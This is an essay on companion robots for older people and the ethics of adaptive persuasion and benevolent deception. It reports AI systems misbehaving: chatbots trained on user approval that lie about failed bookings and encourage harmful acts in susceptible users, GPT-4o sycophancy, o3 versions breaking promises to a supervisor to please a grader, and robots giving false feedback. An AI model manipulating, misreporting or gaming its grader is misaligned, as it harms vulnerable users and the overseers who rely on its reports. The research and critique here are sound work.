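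The doll can also pass on a real person's affection. One 77-year-old woman's daughter recorded a message for it to play in cold weather, advising her mother to stay indoors. The message gave the mother a good reason to stay in and true evidence that her daughter cared. She told Song that the doll looked adorable from that day on, so the product gained some of the fondness her daughter had earned.

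### What the outcome studies found

A six-week study enrolled 69 older people with cognitive decline and grouped them by severity. Depression scores fell among those with very mild impairment, compared with peers in a control group, and cognitive scores rose among those with mild impairment. People with moderate impairment did not improve significantly. The researchers examined three outcomes in three groups, so one of the two improvements could easily be due to chance. Six weeks is also short enough that novelty could explain part of the effect.

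Longer follow-up gives some support to that worry. *Socially Assistive Humanoid Robots* (2022) covers 180 isolated people on low incomes, whose depressive symptoms and quality of life had improved after three months with the doll, but the improvements did not last to six months. The pandemic confined some of them to their homes, which may have weakened the effect. However, *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, a systematic review, also reports that the benefits of social robots shrank over time in several studies.

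The study by Jung and colleagues, mostly at Yonsei University, is larger and more favourable. They assessed 278 users in areas with few doctors before and after about six months with the doll. The average user was 80 years old, nearly nine in ten were women, and 93% lived alone. The changes were small to moderate. The mean score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6.69 to 5.05, and the number of people at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, and users' self-reported scores for taking their medicine reliably rose from 11.2 to 12.2 out of 20.

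The study had no comparison group, and participants also received home-care visits and remote interviews that included counselling. Most of the first surveys took place in winter and the second ones in summer or autumn, when people may feel better anyway. Everyone in the sample had agreed to receive mental health care, so many may have joined at a low point. Among the 14 people whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly, though a real effect could go undetected in so small a group. The paper discloses that the company supported the research project and works with the researchers' hospital. Jung and colleagues call the results preliminary.

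In the usage records, the 21 people who most often started a free conversation with the doll improved by 4.7 points on the depression scale, compared with 1.0 point for the 22 who did so least. None of the other recorded uses, such as stroking the doll or playing its songs and exercises, was significantly linked to improvement. Talking to the doll may have helped, or people may have talked more as they recovered. The study did not test the reminders separately, and the one-point rise in medicine-taking is the closest evidence that they work.

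A newer company study of about 1,230 people has the same weakness, since it also compares the same people before and after using the doll. The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) cites a psychiatrist at the same hospital, who said the group at high risk of depression shrank by 35.7% and the group at high risk of loneliness by 24.7%.

### Better days, but not more company

Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties in Seoul, lost his business in the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s, later divorced and spent periods homeless. He ate irregularly and rarely saw friends. Two years ago a welfare centre gave him a Hyodol, which kept telling him to drink water, take his medicine, eat and go outside. "At first, the nagging annoyed me," he told The Korea Herald. Gradually he began to get up earlier, go for walks and exercise again. He now approves of the nagging, and he can judge it well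 because he remembers what his days were like before. His agreement in advance would have justified the method from the start, but he approved only after he had grown attached to the doll.

When the doll was away for a month being repaired, he felt empty and waited for it to return. He now takes it to the laundromat. The newspaper reports that his routine has improved, but does not mention him seeing anyone more often.

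Bang Chun-ja, 78, had a difficult divorce and fell into severe depression after back surgery. Her doll reminds her about meals and medicine and helps her keep to a routine. She told AFP, in a story carried by The Star, that she prefers it to people. "At this age, there is nothing harder than being hurt by people," she said, adding that the doll never hurts her. She has limited contact with her daughter, who lives far away and is in poor health.

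The two cases suggest that a companion can get a user to eat and walk without bringing anyone new into her life. They don't prove that the doll drove anyone away from human company, because both people were isolated before it arrived, and Bang's reasons for avoiding others are much older than her doll. But a companion may also make an isolated life comfortable enough that the user stops trying to change it. A loneliness questionnaire would not detect this, because a person's score can improve either when she finds more company or when she wants less. Yoon Jae-duk, who has another Korean robot, Dasom, told The Korea Herald that conversations at senior centres never last long and that he wants to hurry home to talk to the robot.

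Other people may also withdraw. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the doll to Bang, has seen it ease depression considerably, but she worries that families will visit less if they think a device is caring for their parents. The doll's records also let social workers check on someone without visiting. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* describes a tool that screens for depression using only records of how people use the doll. It produces many false alarms, which the researchers consider a drawback, although a lonely person might welcome the unnecessary visit.

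Some evidence points the other way. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) analysed eight months of conversations between 12 heavy users and a version of the doll that ran on ChatGPT. Users often introduced the doll to neighbours, relatives and staff, and it gave them something to talk about. But several of the four middle-aged men, who talked to it most, ended the study as lonely as before or lonelier. Four men are too few to draw conclusions from, and lonelier people may simply talk to the doll more. Still, these men lived more like Kim Choong-ki than the widows in the larger studies did.

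### What attachment costs

In *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026) studied how older people living alone come to treat Hyodol as a person. They found that this brings emotional support, conversation, mental stimulation and greater autonomy, but can also bring excessive dependence, frustration and anxiety about mutual care. Both effects come from treating the doll as a person, so a designer cannot easily keep the benefits and remove the drawbacks.

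The anxiety about mutual care arises only with a machine that acts as though it needs looking after. In the conversations that Lee and colleagues analysed, older users began asking the doll whether it had eaten, and later worried about its well-being. One of Song's interviewees put a wool hat on it before going out in the cold. Caring for the doll may be the best part of having it for someone who misses being needed, but it gives someone frail or already anxious a dependant that will always seem to need care.

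### Compared with an empty flat

Defenders of the doll can point to the dangers of living alone and a looming shortage of carers. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which someone dies alone and nobody finds the body for a long time. A presidential committee has warned that the country could be short of 990,000 care workers by 2043. When the 77-year-old with the recorded message fell violently ill one night after eating spoiled food, she squeezed the doll's hand with all her strength, and her daughter rushed over. Given these risks, the doll's habit of calling her "Grandmother" can seem a minor concern.

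However, an alarm button and a pill reminder could work without the grandchild character. The company's best reply is that people ignore plainer devices. Kim Ji-hee says older people dislike smart speakers, which wait for a command, and Jung and colleagues note that earlier care robots had trouble keeping users engaged. The company may well be right, but none of these studies compares the doll with the same reminders in a neutral adult voice, so we cannot tell from them how much of the benefit depends on the character.

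Critics find the character infantilising, and some of Song's interviewees felt the same at first. One man called the doll childish and tedious, another felt suffocated, and an 80-year-old woman said it made her miserable. Both men later warmed to it, which defenders can take as a sign that the embarrassment passes. Critics could answer that lonely people get used to many things they should not have to accept.

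The doll's affection is a more serious problem because, as far as anyone knows, the doll feels none. Jung and Kim describe a dispute in which Robert Sparrow and Amanda Sharkey argue that artificial empathy may amount to moral deception, while Kate Darling and David Gunkel suggest that the user's experience of being cared for is what counts. The second view is more convincing for someone like Bang, who knows she is holding a doll and enjoys it anyway, than for people who may forget that it is a doll. Asia Economy's *Gumi Dementia Safety Center Provides AI Care Robot 'Hyodol' Service* reports that a public clinic planned to give the doll to 14 patients with mild dementia. If one of these patients comes to believe that a child is waiting for her at home, both her pleasure and any guilt she feels about going out rest on a false belief.

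Jung and Kim recommend transparent prompting, an easy way to refuse and human oversight, so that comfort does not become coercion. The company could also change the scripts. Preventing lonely deaths justifies the alarm and probably the reminders, but not telling a woman who has been out that a child waited for her all day. The doll could welcome her just as warmly and ask who she had seen.

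## A drinks robot that learns which words persuade

ElliQ's software adjusts its suggestions according to how users respond, but Intuition Robotics does not disclose the details. Researchers at the University of Augsburg in Germany built a far simpler robot that recommends drinks, and published its whole learning method. *Drink-O-Mender* (Ritschel, Seiderer and colleagues, 2018) describes what the robot senses, what it can say and how it learns which line to use.

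### Five drinks and two lines

The robot was a Reeti, which has a movable head and a soft face that can smile or look confused. It stood on a table with tomato juice, iced tea, apple juice, orange juice and grape juice. An optical sensor in each container's holder detected when a visitor lifted the container out. A laser sensor detected whether anyone was standing at the table, and a scale weighed the visitor's filled cup.

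Before the visitor chose, the robot took one of two actions. It either began by warning that grape juice has a relatively high number of calories, or drew attention to tomato juice and iced tea, which had the fewest. Each action had several scripted wordings with the same meaning. Once the visitor had poured a drink, the software calculated a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 − (calories of the chosen drink ÷ calories of grape juice) × (amount poured ÷ capacity of the cup)

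A full cup of grape juice therefore scored 0, a full cup of a drink with half the calories scored 0.5, and a tenth of a cup of grape juice scored 0.9. The formula thus favoured drinking less as well as choosing a drink with fewer calories. That is reasonable at a stall about calories, but in the home of a frail woman who forgets to drink, the same formula would favour whichever of the robot's lines put her off drinking.

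The software kept a running average of the rewards that followed each action. Four times in five it used the action with the higher average, and otherwise it picked one at random in case the averages were misleading. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while playing them.

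The group showed the robot for four hours at a public science night in Augsburg in May 2018 and logged 78 interactions. The software came to favour the warning about grape juice. Visitors still took grape juice 32 times, compared with 25 for apple and orange juice together and 21 for tomato juice and iced tea together. Nobody recorded what people drank when the robot was silent, so the warning may have put a few visitors off grape juice or drawn others to it. Ten of the readings were also wrong, for example because visitors put the heavy juice container on the scale instead of the cup. Ritschel and colleagues conclude that the robot needs better arguments before anyone can assess whether the adaptation works.

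The group had restricted the robot to polite suggestions to avoid patronising people. Many visitors found it cute, but one thought nobody would take advice from a toy. The group suggested that a later version adapt its manner as well as its content.

### Two homes and eight kinds of politeness

A year later, *Adaptive Linguistic Style for an Assistive Robotic Health Companion* (Ritschel, Seiderer and colleagues, 2019) described a robot that did this in people's homes. A woman of 64 and a man of 61 each had it for a week. It offered news, games and reminders, and recommended things like drinking enough, doing gymnastics and airing the room. It could phrase each recommendation in eight ways, including as a direct command, a request, a question, a hint, a goal it shared with the user or a wish of its own.

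After the robot spoke, two buttons lit up and the user had 30 seconds to press plus or minus. The software favoured the style with the best average rating so far, but gave extra credit to styles it had seldom tried. The woman rated recommendations 217 times and the man 188 times. She liked recommendations phrased as commands, requests or the robot's own wishes, while he liked questions, indirect suggestions and hints, and rated requests lowest. Two people are too few to generalise about older users, but any single fixed style would probably have suited one of these two badly.

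The buttons recorded whether the users liked the robot's wording, and the study does not report whether either of them did more gymnastics. The ratings were unreliable even as a measure of liking, because the woman consistently gave a minus when the robot read out bad news, although the researchers had asked for ratings of the language alone. This robot could change only its style, but one that could also choose its content could have learned from the same ratings to keep bad news from her.

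Neither user noticed the adaptation, although the man did notice the robot switching between the formal and informal German words for "you". Ritschel and colleagues consider this a good result because the learning did not disturb anyone. Susser and colleagues are more suspicious of unnoticed influence, but they call it manipulation only if it also exploits a weakness, and preferring a question to a command is hardly a weakness. The users also knew that they were rating the robot's language, though not which aspects of it were changing, so they were better off than someone whose robot learns from whether he gives in.

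### How a learner arrives at guilt

Suppose the widower's robot has two ways to suggest lunch. It can state that he has eaten nothing since breakfast, or it can try to make him feel guilty by saying that it will be sad if he doesn't eat. All the figures in this example are invented. He agrees 30% of the time after the plain fact and 45% of the time after the guilt-laden line. The software starts without these rates. It scores each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and keeps an average for each line. It usually repeats the line with the higher average, but one time in ten it picks a line at random.

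After 20 tries of each line, a typical record would be six yeses for the fact and nine for the guilt, or averages of 0.30 and 0.45. Luck may put the fact ahead for a while, but the random picks keep testing both lines, so the averages eventually settle near the true rates. From then on, the robot uses guilt 95% of the time, because it repeats the best option in 90% of cases and picks guilt in half of the other 10%.

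Nobody told the robot to manipulate him, and nothing in the software represents guilt. The maker might not know about the manipulation, because a chart of results would show only that acceptance rose from about 38%, when the robot was using both lines equally, to about 44%.

Definitions of manipulation that require an intention, such as Susser and colleagues', don't easily cover this example, because nobody intended to exploit the widower's sympathy, at least until someone at the company read the records and left the software running. Klenk's account fits more easily, because the designers let the software choose its method by counting yeses, regardless of whether a line shows the widower a reason to eat.

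The result also depends on what the designers let the robot say. Drink-O-Mender had only two statements to choose from, both true, so at worst it could pick the less useful one. The widower's robot could not learn to use a guilt-laden line if its designers had not given it one.

Separate records for each user would make the pattern harder to spot. If the widower's neighbour dislikes being made to feel guilty and agrees only 20% of the time when her robot uses that line, the robot will learn to state the plain fact instead. An inspector who tested the product on people like her would find nothing wrong.

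### Subtracting for regret

One remedy is to reduce the reward when the user later regrets agreeing. Suppose each regret subtracts one point, and the widower regrets one in ten of his agreements when the robot states the plain fact, but half of them when it uses the guilt-laden line.

| Invented figures | Plain fact | Guilt-laden line |
|---|---|---|
| Requests he agrees to | 30% | 45% |
| Requests he agrees to and later regrets | 3% | 22.5% |
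| Average reward, counting agreement only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average reward, minus one point for each regret | 0.27 | 0.225 |
| The same, if the robot detects only a third of the regrets | 0.29 | 0.375 |

With the full subtraction, the plain fact scores higher than guilt, and the robot uses it 95% of the time. If the robot detects only a third of the regrets, guilt scores higher again. On these figures, it has to detect about 77% of them for the plain fact to score higher. The designers could subtract more for each regret to allow for those the robot misses, but they would have to know roughly how many it misses.

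Compliance is easy to measure because it happens immediately and in front of the robot, where a scale can register a cup and a microphone can pick up a yes. The user may feel regret only days later, when he is alone or talking to somebody else. His regret may also have nothing to do with the robot's methods. For example, he could regret calling his sister at the robot's honest suggestion because she was rude to him. If the robot asks whether he minded, it can learn to influence his answer too.

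Some people never regret being misled because they never find out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Potential for severe distortion was rare, and even the most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it continued to believe it. Others sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with one commenting "it wasn't me".

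In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Users gave well below average ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and said so. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. A home robot might detect more because it sees the same person every day, but it would still miss any regret that person didn't express.

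### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

A language model can compose almost any sentence, so a designer can't remove appeals to guilt by deleting lines from a short list. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, in which replies receive scores and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. If the scores come from users, training can reinforce anything that wins their approval, including manipulation.

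Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using models that are small by today's standards. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model wrote thousands of opening situations, such as a user who is tempted to drink, gamble, overeat or withdraw from other people, or who wants to book a flight. In most scenarios, a second copy of Llama played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then retrained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process.

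Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking scenario, the booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this, and the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through. In the therapy scenario, it learned to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. One simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory.

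Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that most gave high ratings to sound advice and only a susceptible minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The chatbot could read notes on each user's character, which described the susceptible users as gullible or over-reliant on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly.

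The chatbot did not need the word "gullible" to tell which users were susceptible. In one variant, the notes said only that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the difference faster than before. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A companion robot that remembers its user's habits and moods has far more information about that user than a favourite colour.

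The researchers tried two main remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data. The chatbot remained about as harmful in the therapy scenario but looked safer on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed. Second, the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the error and began talking users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, which an outsider would find harder to recognise as a fault.

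When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not show how a model reaches its answer. Still, a company could not treat kind-sounding reasoning as proof that its companion was acting kindly.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The study therefore shows what this kind of training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

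### Approval from real users

Meta has since trained a chatbot partly on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the product a week later. They trained a model to predict which replies would earn a heart, and combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety.

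In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving hearts a moderate weight in training raised their rate by 9.7%, and a heavier weight raised it by 28%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often, because users often add a heart as they leave. With the heavier weight, replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish.

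Saying goodbye too often is a much milder fault than encouraging theft. Han and colleagues do not report that the chatbot singled out vulnerable people, but they don't describe testing for it either. They say in their introduction that helpfulness held up, but their detailed results show a loss of 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavier one. Rewarding hearts also penalized justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart when they are told no. A companion that sometimes has to tell its user something unwelcome would face the same pressure.

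OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, excessively agreeable. The company acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

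### Learning to please the grader

Drink-O-Mender's software repeats whatever scored well, without representing the scale that produces the scores. A capable language model can form beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its answers, and act on them. This is hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to score well and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

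In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only with a certain editing tool, and required them to promise a supervisor not to use it.

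The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought would score well. In 14 tests on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, including when users wanted something else.

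These results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues accept that other runs could differ. The grader was also an automated program rather than a lonely person rating a companion. Still, the finding makes checking for regret look like a weaker remedy, because a companion that had learned to track its grader might behave well where it expected such a check and less well elsewhere.

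### What is known about robots at home

The Augsburg home study shows that a robot can learn a person's preferences within a week from a few hundred button presses, without the person noticing. None of these experiments shows a commercial companion robot learning to manipulate its owner. Most makers do not publish what counts as success for their products, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. A human scriptwriter, not a learning system, wrote the most troubling line from a home product so far, the Hyodol doll's complaint that it had waited all day.

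A company that builds a companion on a general chatbot also takes on the effects of training that it did not design and may not be able to inspect. One version of Hyodol, for example, ran on ChatGPT. Even a company that never trains on its own customers' approval could sell a companion that someone else trained to be agreeable.

ElliQ is the clearest case for concern because it is known to learn partly from whether users accept its suggestions. Its other signal, how well an activity serves the user's goal, could work much like the subtraction for regret if the robot could measure it well. If the acceptance rate rose from 60% to 70%, the robot might have found better moments to speak or wordings that lonely people find hard to refuse, and we couldn't tell which from the rate alone.

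## Machines that mislead people for their own good

A robot that learns from its users' answers may end up misleading them even if nobody planned it. Other researchers have built machines that mislead people on purpose, expecting them to benefit. One of the clearest examples is a robot for exercising injured hands.

### A screen that shows less than the patient did

In the early 2000s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on therapy for people whose hands had stayed weak long after a stroke or brain injury. According to the Robotics Institute's *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation*, a long period without improvement may discourage these patients from trying to exceed their usual level. The group wanted to get them past that level without their noticing.

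The patient put a fingertip into a cuff on a small robot arm, which resisted the finger's movement and measured it. Fagan, Matsuoka and Klatzky (2003) had people press against a simulated spring until a screen showed that they had reached a target force, and then hold that force.

The deception was in the scale of the display. In a made-up example, a woman pressed with a force of 10 yesterday and the screen showed 10. Today the software shows only nine tenths of her true force, so when she presses with 10 again, she sees 9. She pushes harder until she sees 10, which takes a force of about 11. The software can then gradually increase the distortion.

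Patients who noticed the distortion might stop trusting the screen, so the group measured how much distortion would go unnoticed. *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* (Brewer, Fagan and colleagues, 2005) reports the "just noticeable difference", the smallest change that a person can reliably perceive. For force, it was 19.7% in people aged 18 to 35, 31% in people aged 61 to 80 and 46% in the one patient tested, who had a brain injury. For distance moved, the figures were 13%, 16% and 45%. If that patient was typical, the people who most need the therapy are also the least likely to notice the distortion.

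Gradual distortion could go much further. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2004), in *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired*, report that distorted feedback led young participants to increase their force by 30%, older participants by 72.5%, and one person with a motor impairment by 97.7%. Neither the young nor the older group detected the distortion. They did not feel the extra work either, because their effort ratings followed the screen almost perfectly, even when it was wrong.

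The evidence that this helps patients recover is much weaker. Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2006), in *Initial Therapeutic Results of Visual Feedback Manipulation in Robotic Rehabilitation*, treated three patients for six weeks. All three could do more with their hands afterwards, and all had underestimated their ability when the researchers assessed them at the start of each session. But there was no untreated group, and six weeks of intensive practice might have helped without the distortion. The programme also used a method called "progression". If that meant raising the target openly, some of the benefit needed no deception.

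*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, cites the 2005 paper as showing better rehabilitation outcomes, but that paper measured what people could perceive and only laid the groundwork for testing the therapy. Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky tested a related trick in *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation*. They had 51 healthy people practise a pinching movement and made some of their errors look 20% larger. This changed which finger improved most but did not speed up learning overall. The project is no longer active.

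Even if the method works, it has two drawbacks. If the distortion grows as a patient gets stronger, the screen shows her no progress, which is what discourages patients. She may also press too hard because she judges her effort by a false display. A therapist could address both problems by monitoring the true figures and showing them to her at the end.

### Lies that also pay the developer

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) defined benevolent deception as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer" and argued that designers should study it openly. They thought the stigma attached to deception had led researchers to focus on eliminating the malicious kind and ignore the useful kind. They questioned an ideal of honest design that Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* links to the principles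 of the designer Dieter Rams.

The last five words of that definition make it very broad. It covers the hand robot, but it also covers Hyodol's complaint that it waited all day for its owner, which may make her feel needed and also keeps her attached to the product.

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin set a stricter condition. A robot should deceive a person only when this benefits that person, and never for its own advantage. Like Adar and colleagues, they borrow from criminology and treat deception as requiring a motive, a method and an opportunity. The robot has a motive if deceiving the person would help them. Only the motive sets a moral limit, because selfish deception also requires a method and an opportunity.

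Their examples come from human life. Doctors give placebos, and rescuers play down an injury to keep a victim calm. A German nursing home has a fake bus stop outside, where residents with Alzheimer's disease who wander off to catch a bus home can wait safely.

To find out whether a robot's deception could help, Shim and Arkin recruited 34 people with an average age of 69. The participants sorted pills into weekly boxes while answering ten memory questions about lists of letters. After each answer, either a small humanoid robot made a happy or disappointed gesture, or a screen turned green or red. The feedback was always true for half of the participants, but for the other half it became falsely positive once they had got more than two answers wrong.

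The deceived group reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. They averaged 5.3 correct answers on the memory questions, against 6.6 in the honest group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shim and Arkin read the ratings as a sign of greater engagement. Lower effort could equally mean that people tried less hard because they believed they were doing well, which would be harmful in rehabilitation. The researchers also deceived participants in their favor, telling them that their pay depended on performance and then paying everyone the maximum.

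The requirement that the deceived person should benefit leaves open how to weigh one benefit to that person against another. False praise can spare a man frustration in the moment but also hide from him that his memory is getting worse, which he might want to tell his doctor. It is also unclear how to judge a deception that benefits carers too. The fake bus stop protects residents, but it also saves staff from having to search for them.

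The hardest case is deception that benefits the developer. A robot seeks no advantage of its own, so a rule against self-serving deception by robots has to apply to the company behind it. Banning every lie that benefits a company would rule out even the hand robot if somebody sold it. A more workable test is whether the company's gain depends on the user benefiting too. A company selling the hand robot profits from the distortion mainly if patients recover, but one selling a companion profits from a lie that increases attachment even if the lie leaves the user worse off. Neither paper's definition requires the designer to try an honest method first, though a company that had tried one and seen it fail would have a much better case for deception.

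### What people accept

Public opinion helps show what users would agree to, though it cannot settle whether a lie is right. For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) recruited 498 people online, with an average age of 37, and had each read one of three short stories.

In one story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. The robot says he will be home soon, though he died about three years ago. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a shop robot helps carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow, although it has no feelings, and a worried colleague tells it to stop.

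| What the robot does | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Readers who thought it unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Maria that her dead husband will be home soon | +22.7 | 62.4 | 10 of 169 |
| Films a guest secretly | −74.6 | 78.3 | 58 of 161 |
| Pretends to feel pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 38 of 166 |

Readers found the lie to Maria and the feigned pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned pain. Most who defended the lie said it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. In the filming story, 111 readers also blamed the owner or manager of the house.

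Approval of the lie was weaker than the average suggests, because opinions varied widely. The story also made the lie look unavoidable, since the robot had to respond and could not call the doctor every time. It did not mention that the robot could ask Maria to talk about her husband. Only the lie to Maria was meant to benefit the person deceived, so the study cannot show whether readers objected to feigned pain itself or to the fact that it did not benefit the robot's colleague.

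Melo Cruz and colleagues, including Arkin and Borenstein, varied the risk instead. They ran three surveys of 100 Americans each and kept 78 to 86 responses from each. The possible deceiver was a person in one survey and a robot in the other two, described in text alone or with videos as well. Respondents considered false encouragement for a 70-year-old learning to sort pills, a swimming teacher's false promise to catch a child who jumps into deep water, and letting a child or an older adult win a board game.

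When the deceiver was a robot, only 14% of answers in the text survey and 23% in the video survey accepted deception about the pills. For the board game with an older adult, 60% and 52% accepted it. The most common objection to lying about the pills was that a mistake could kill. These results fit badly with the hope that robots will encourage older people during this kind of training, although Shim and Arkin's robot gave false feedback only on the memory questions, not on the pills.

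When the learner was calm and doing well, respondents to the text survey about robots were more willing to deceive the child than the older adult. Of the 82 respondents, 24 would deceive only the child and five would deceive only the older adult. But the child was learning to swim and the adult was sorting pills, so the difference may have come from the task. In the board game, where the two situations matched, age made little consistent difference. Some respondents called it insulting and patronising to let an older player win.

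These were mostly younger people judging lies told to someone else. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, asked people about being deceived themselves. In June 2020 they surveyed 825 members of an online research panel in Oregon, 60% of whom were over 64. They showed pictures of two products, one of them ElliQ, then asked how comfortable people would be, if they had dementia, with their main support person letting them believe that an artificial companion was a real human.

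Overall, 69.3% were uncomfortable, most of them very uncomfortable. The figure was 73% among those aged 65 or over and 64% among younger people. Those who had noticed memory problems were no more willing than the rest. The sample was about 95% white, well educated and mostly confident with computers. People who were more confident with computers tended to be more comfortable, so a more typical group of older Americans might object even more.

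The Oregon result is compatible with the approval of the lie to Maria. One false answer that spares a woman grief is a smaller deception than a lasting mistake about who is keeping her company. People may also accept a lie more easily when it is told to someone else. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, an older participant rejected the idea of giving a robot the voice of a loved one: "That would deceive me, I don't want that."

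### Delusion, betrayal and comfort

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a broader objection in a 2002 article about robot dogs. He argued that people who benefit much from such a companion must be mistaken about what it is, because the comfort depends on believing that it cares about them. He held that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that it is wrong for a manufacturer to rely on the mistake.

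How many products this criticism applies to depends on how deception is defined. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) sets out several rival definitions. Wallach and Allen consider it deceptive just to give a robot human-like social cues. Sorell and Draper call a robot deceptive only if its design misleads someone into believing it is a real person or animal. ElliQ's swivelling head would be deceptive under the first definition, but ElliQ deceives hardly anybody under the second.

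Neither definition fits a common case well. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* mentions older people who may fear that their robot will forget them while they are away from home. These people know it is a robot, so Sorell and Draper would not count them as deceived, but they seem to think it has a relationship with them that could fade. Sparrow's objection is strongest for people like them and much weaker for those who, as with Hyodol, know they are holding a doll.

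John Danaher, another philosopher, divides robotic deception into three categories by what the false belief is about. Rosero and colleagues based their three stories on these categories. External state deception misleads people about the outside world, as the lie to Maria does. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has an ability or feeling it lacks, such as pain. Hidden state deception conceals an ability or internal state it has, such as the fact that its camera is recording. In the widower's kitchen, the invented worry about his sister counts as external state deception, the robot's sadness as superficial and the concealed link between his devices as hidden.

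Danaher regards hidden state deception as especially serious, because users who discover it may feel betrayed and the relationship may never recover. He and others think that displays of emotion need not be deceptive if the robot shows them consistently in fitting situations and its design gives people the right expectations. On this view, Sparrow is worried about the wrong thing, because a companion's smile matters less than what its sensors are doing without the user's knowledge.

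That argument is persuasive for an adult who understands the machine, but less so for people who can't form the right expectations, however well the designers behave. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) applies Danaher's categories to a robot for autistic children and agrees that hidden states are the most likely to cause harm. But it adds that a child may gradually come to believe in a social relationship that the robot cannot have. The same could happen to someone with dementia, and a company that markets a companion to people with dementia can foresee it.

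Defenders of comforting lies draw the opposite conclusion from the same disability. If the robot tells Maria the truth, she learns of her husband's death as if for the first time. By evening she may have forgotten it and ask again. People usually need the truth because they plan their lives around it, but she can't remember this fact long enough to do that, so hearing it only causes her pain. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* points out that benevolent deception has always been part of medical care, and cites the view that acting morally may even require it.

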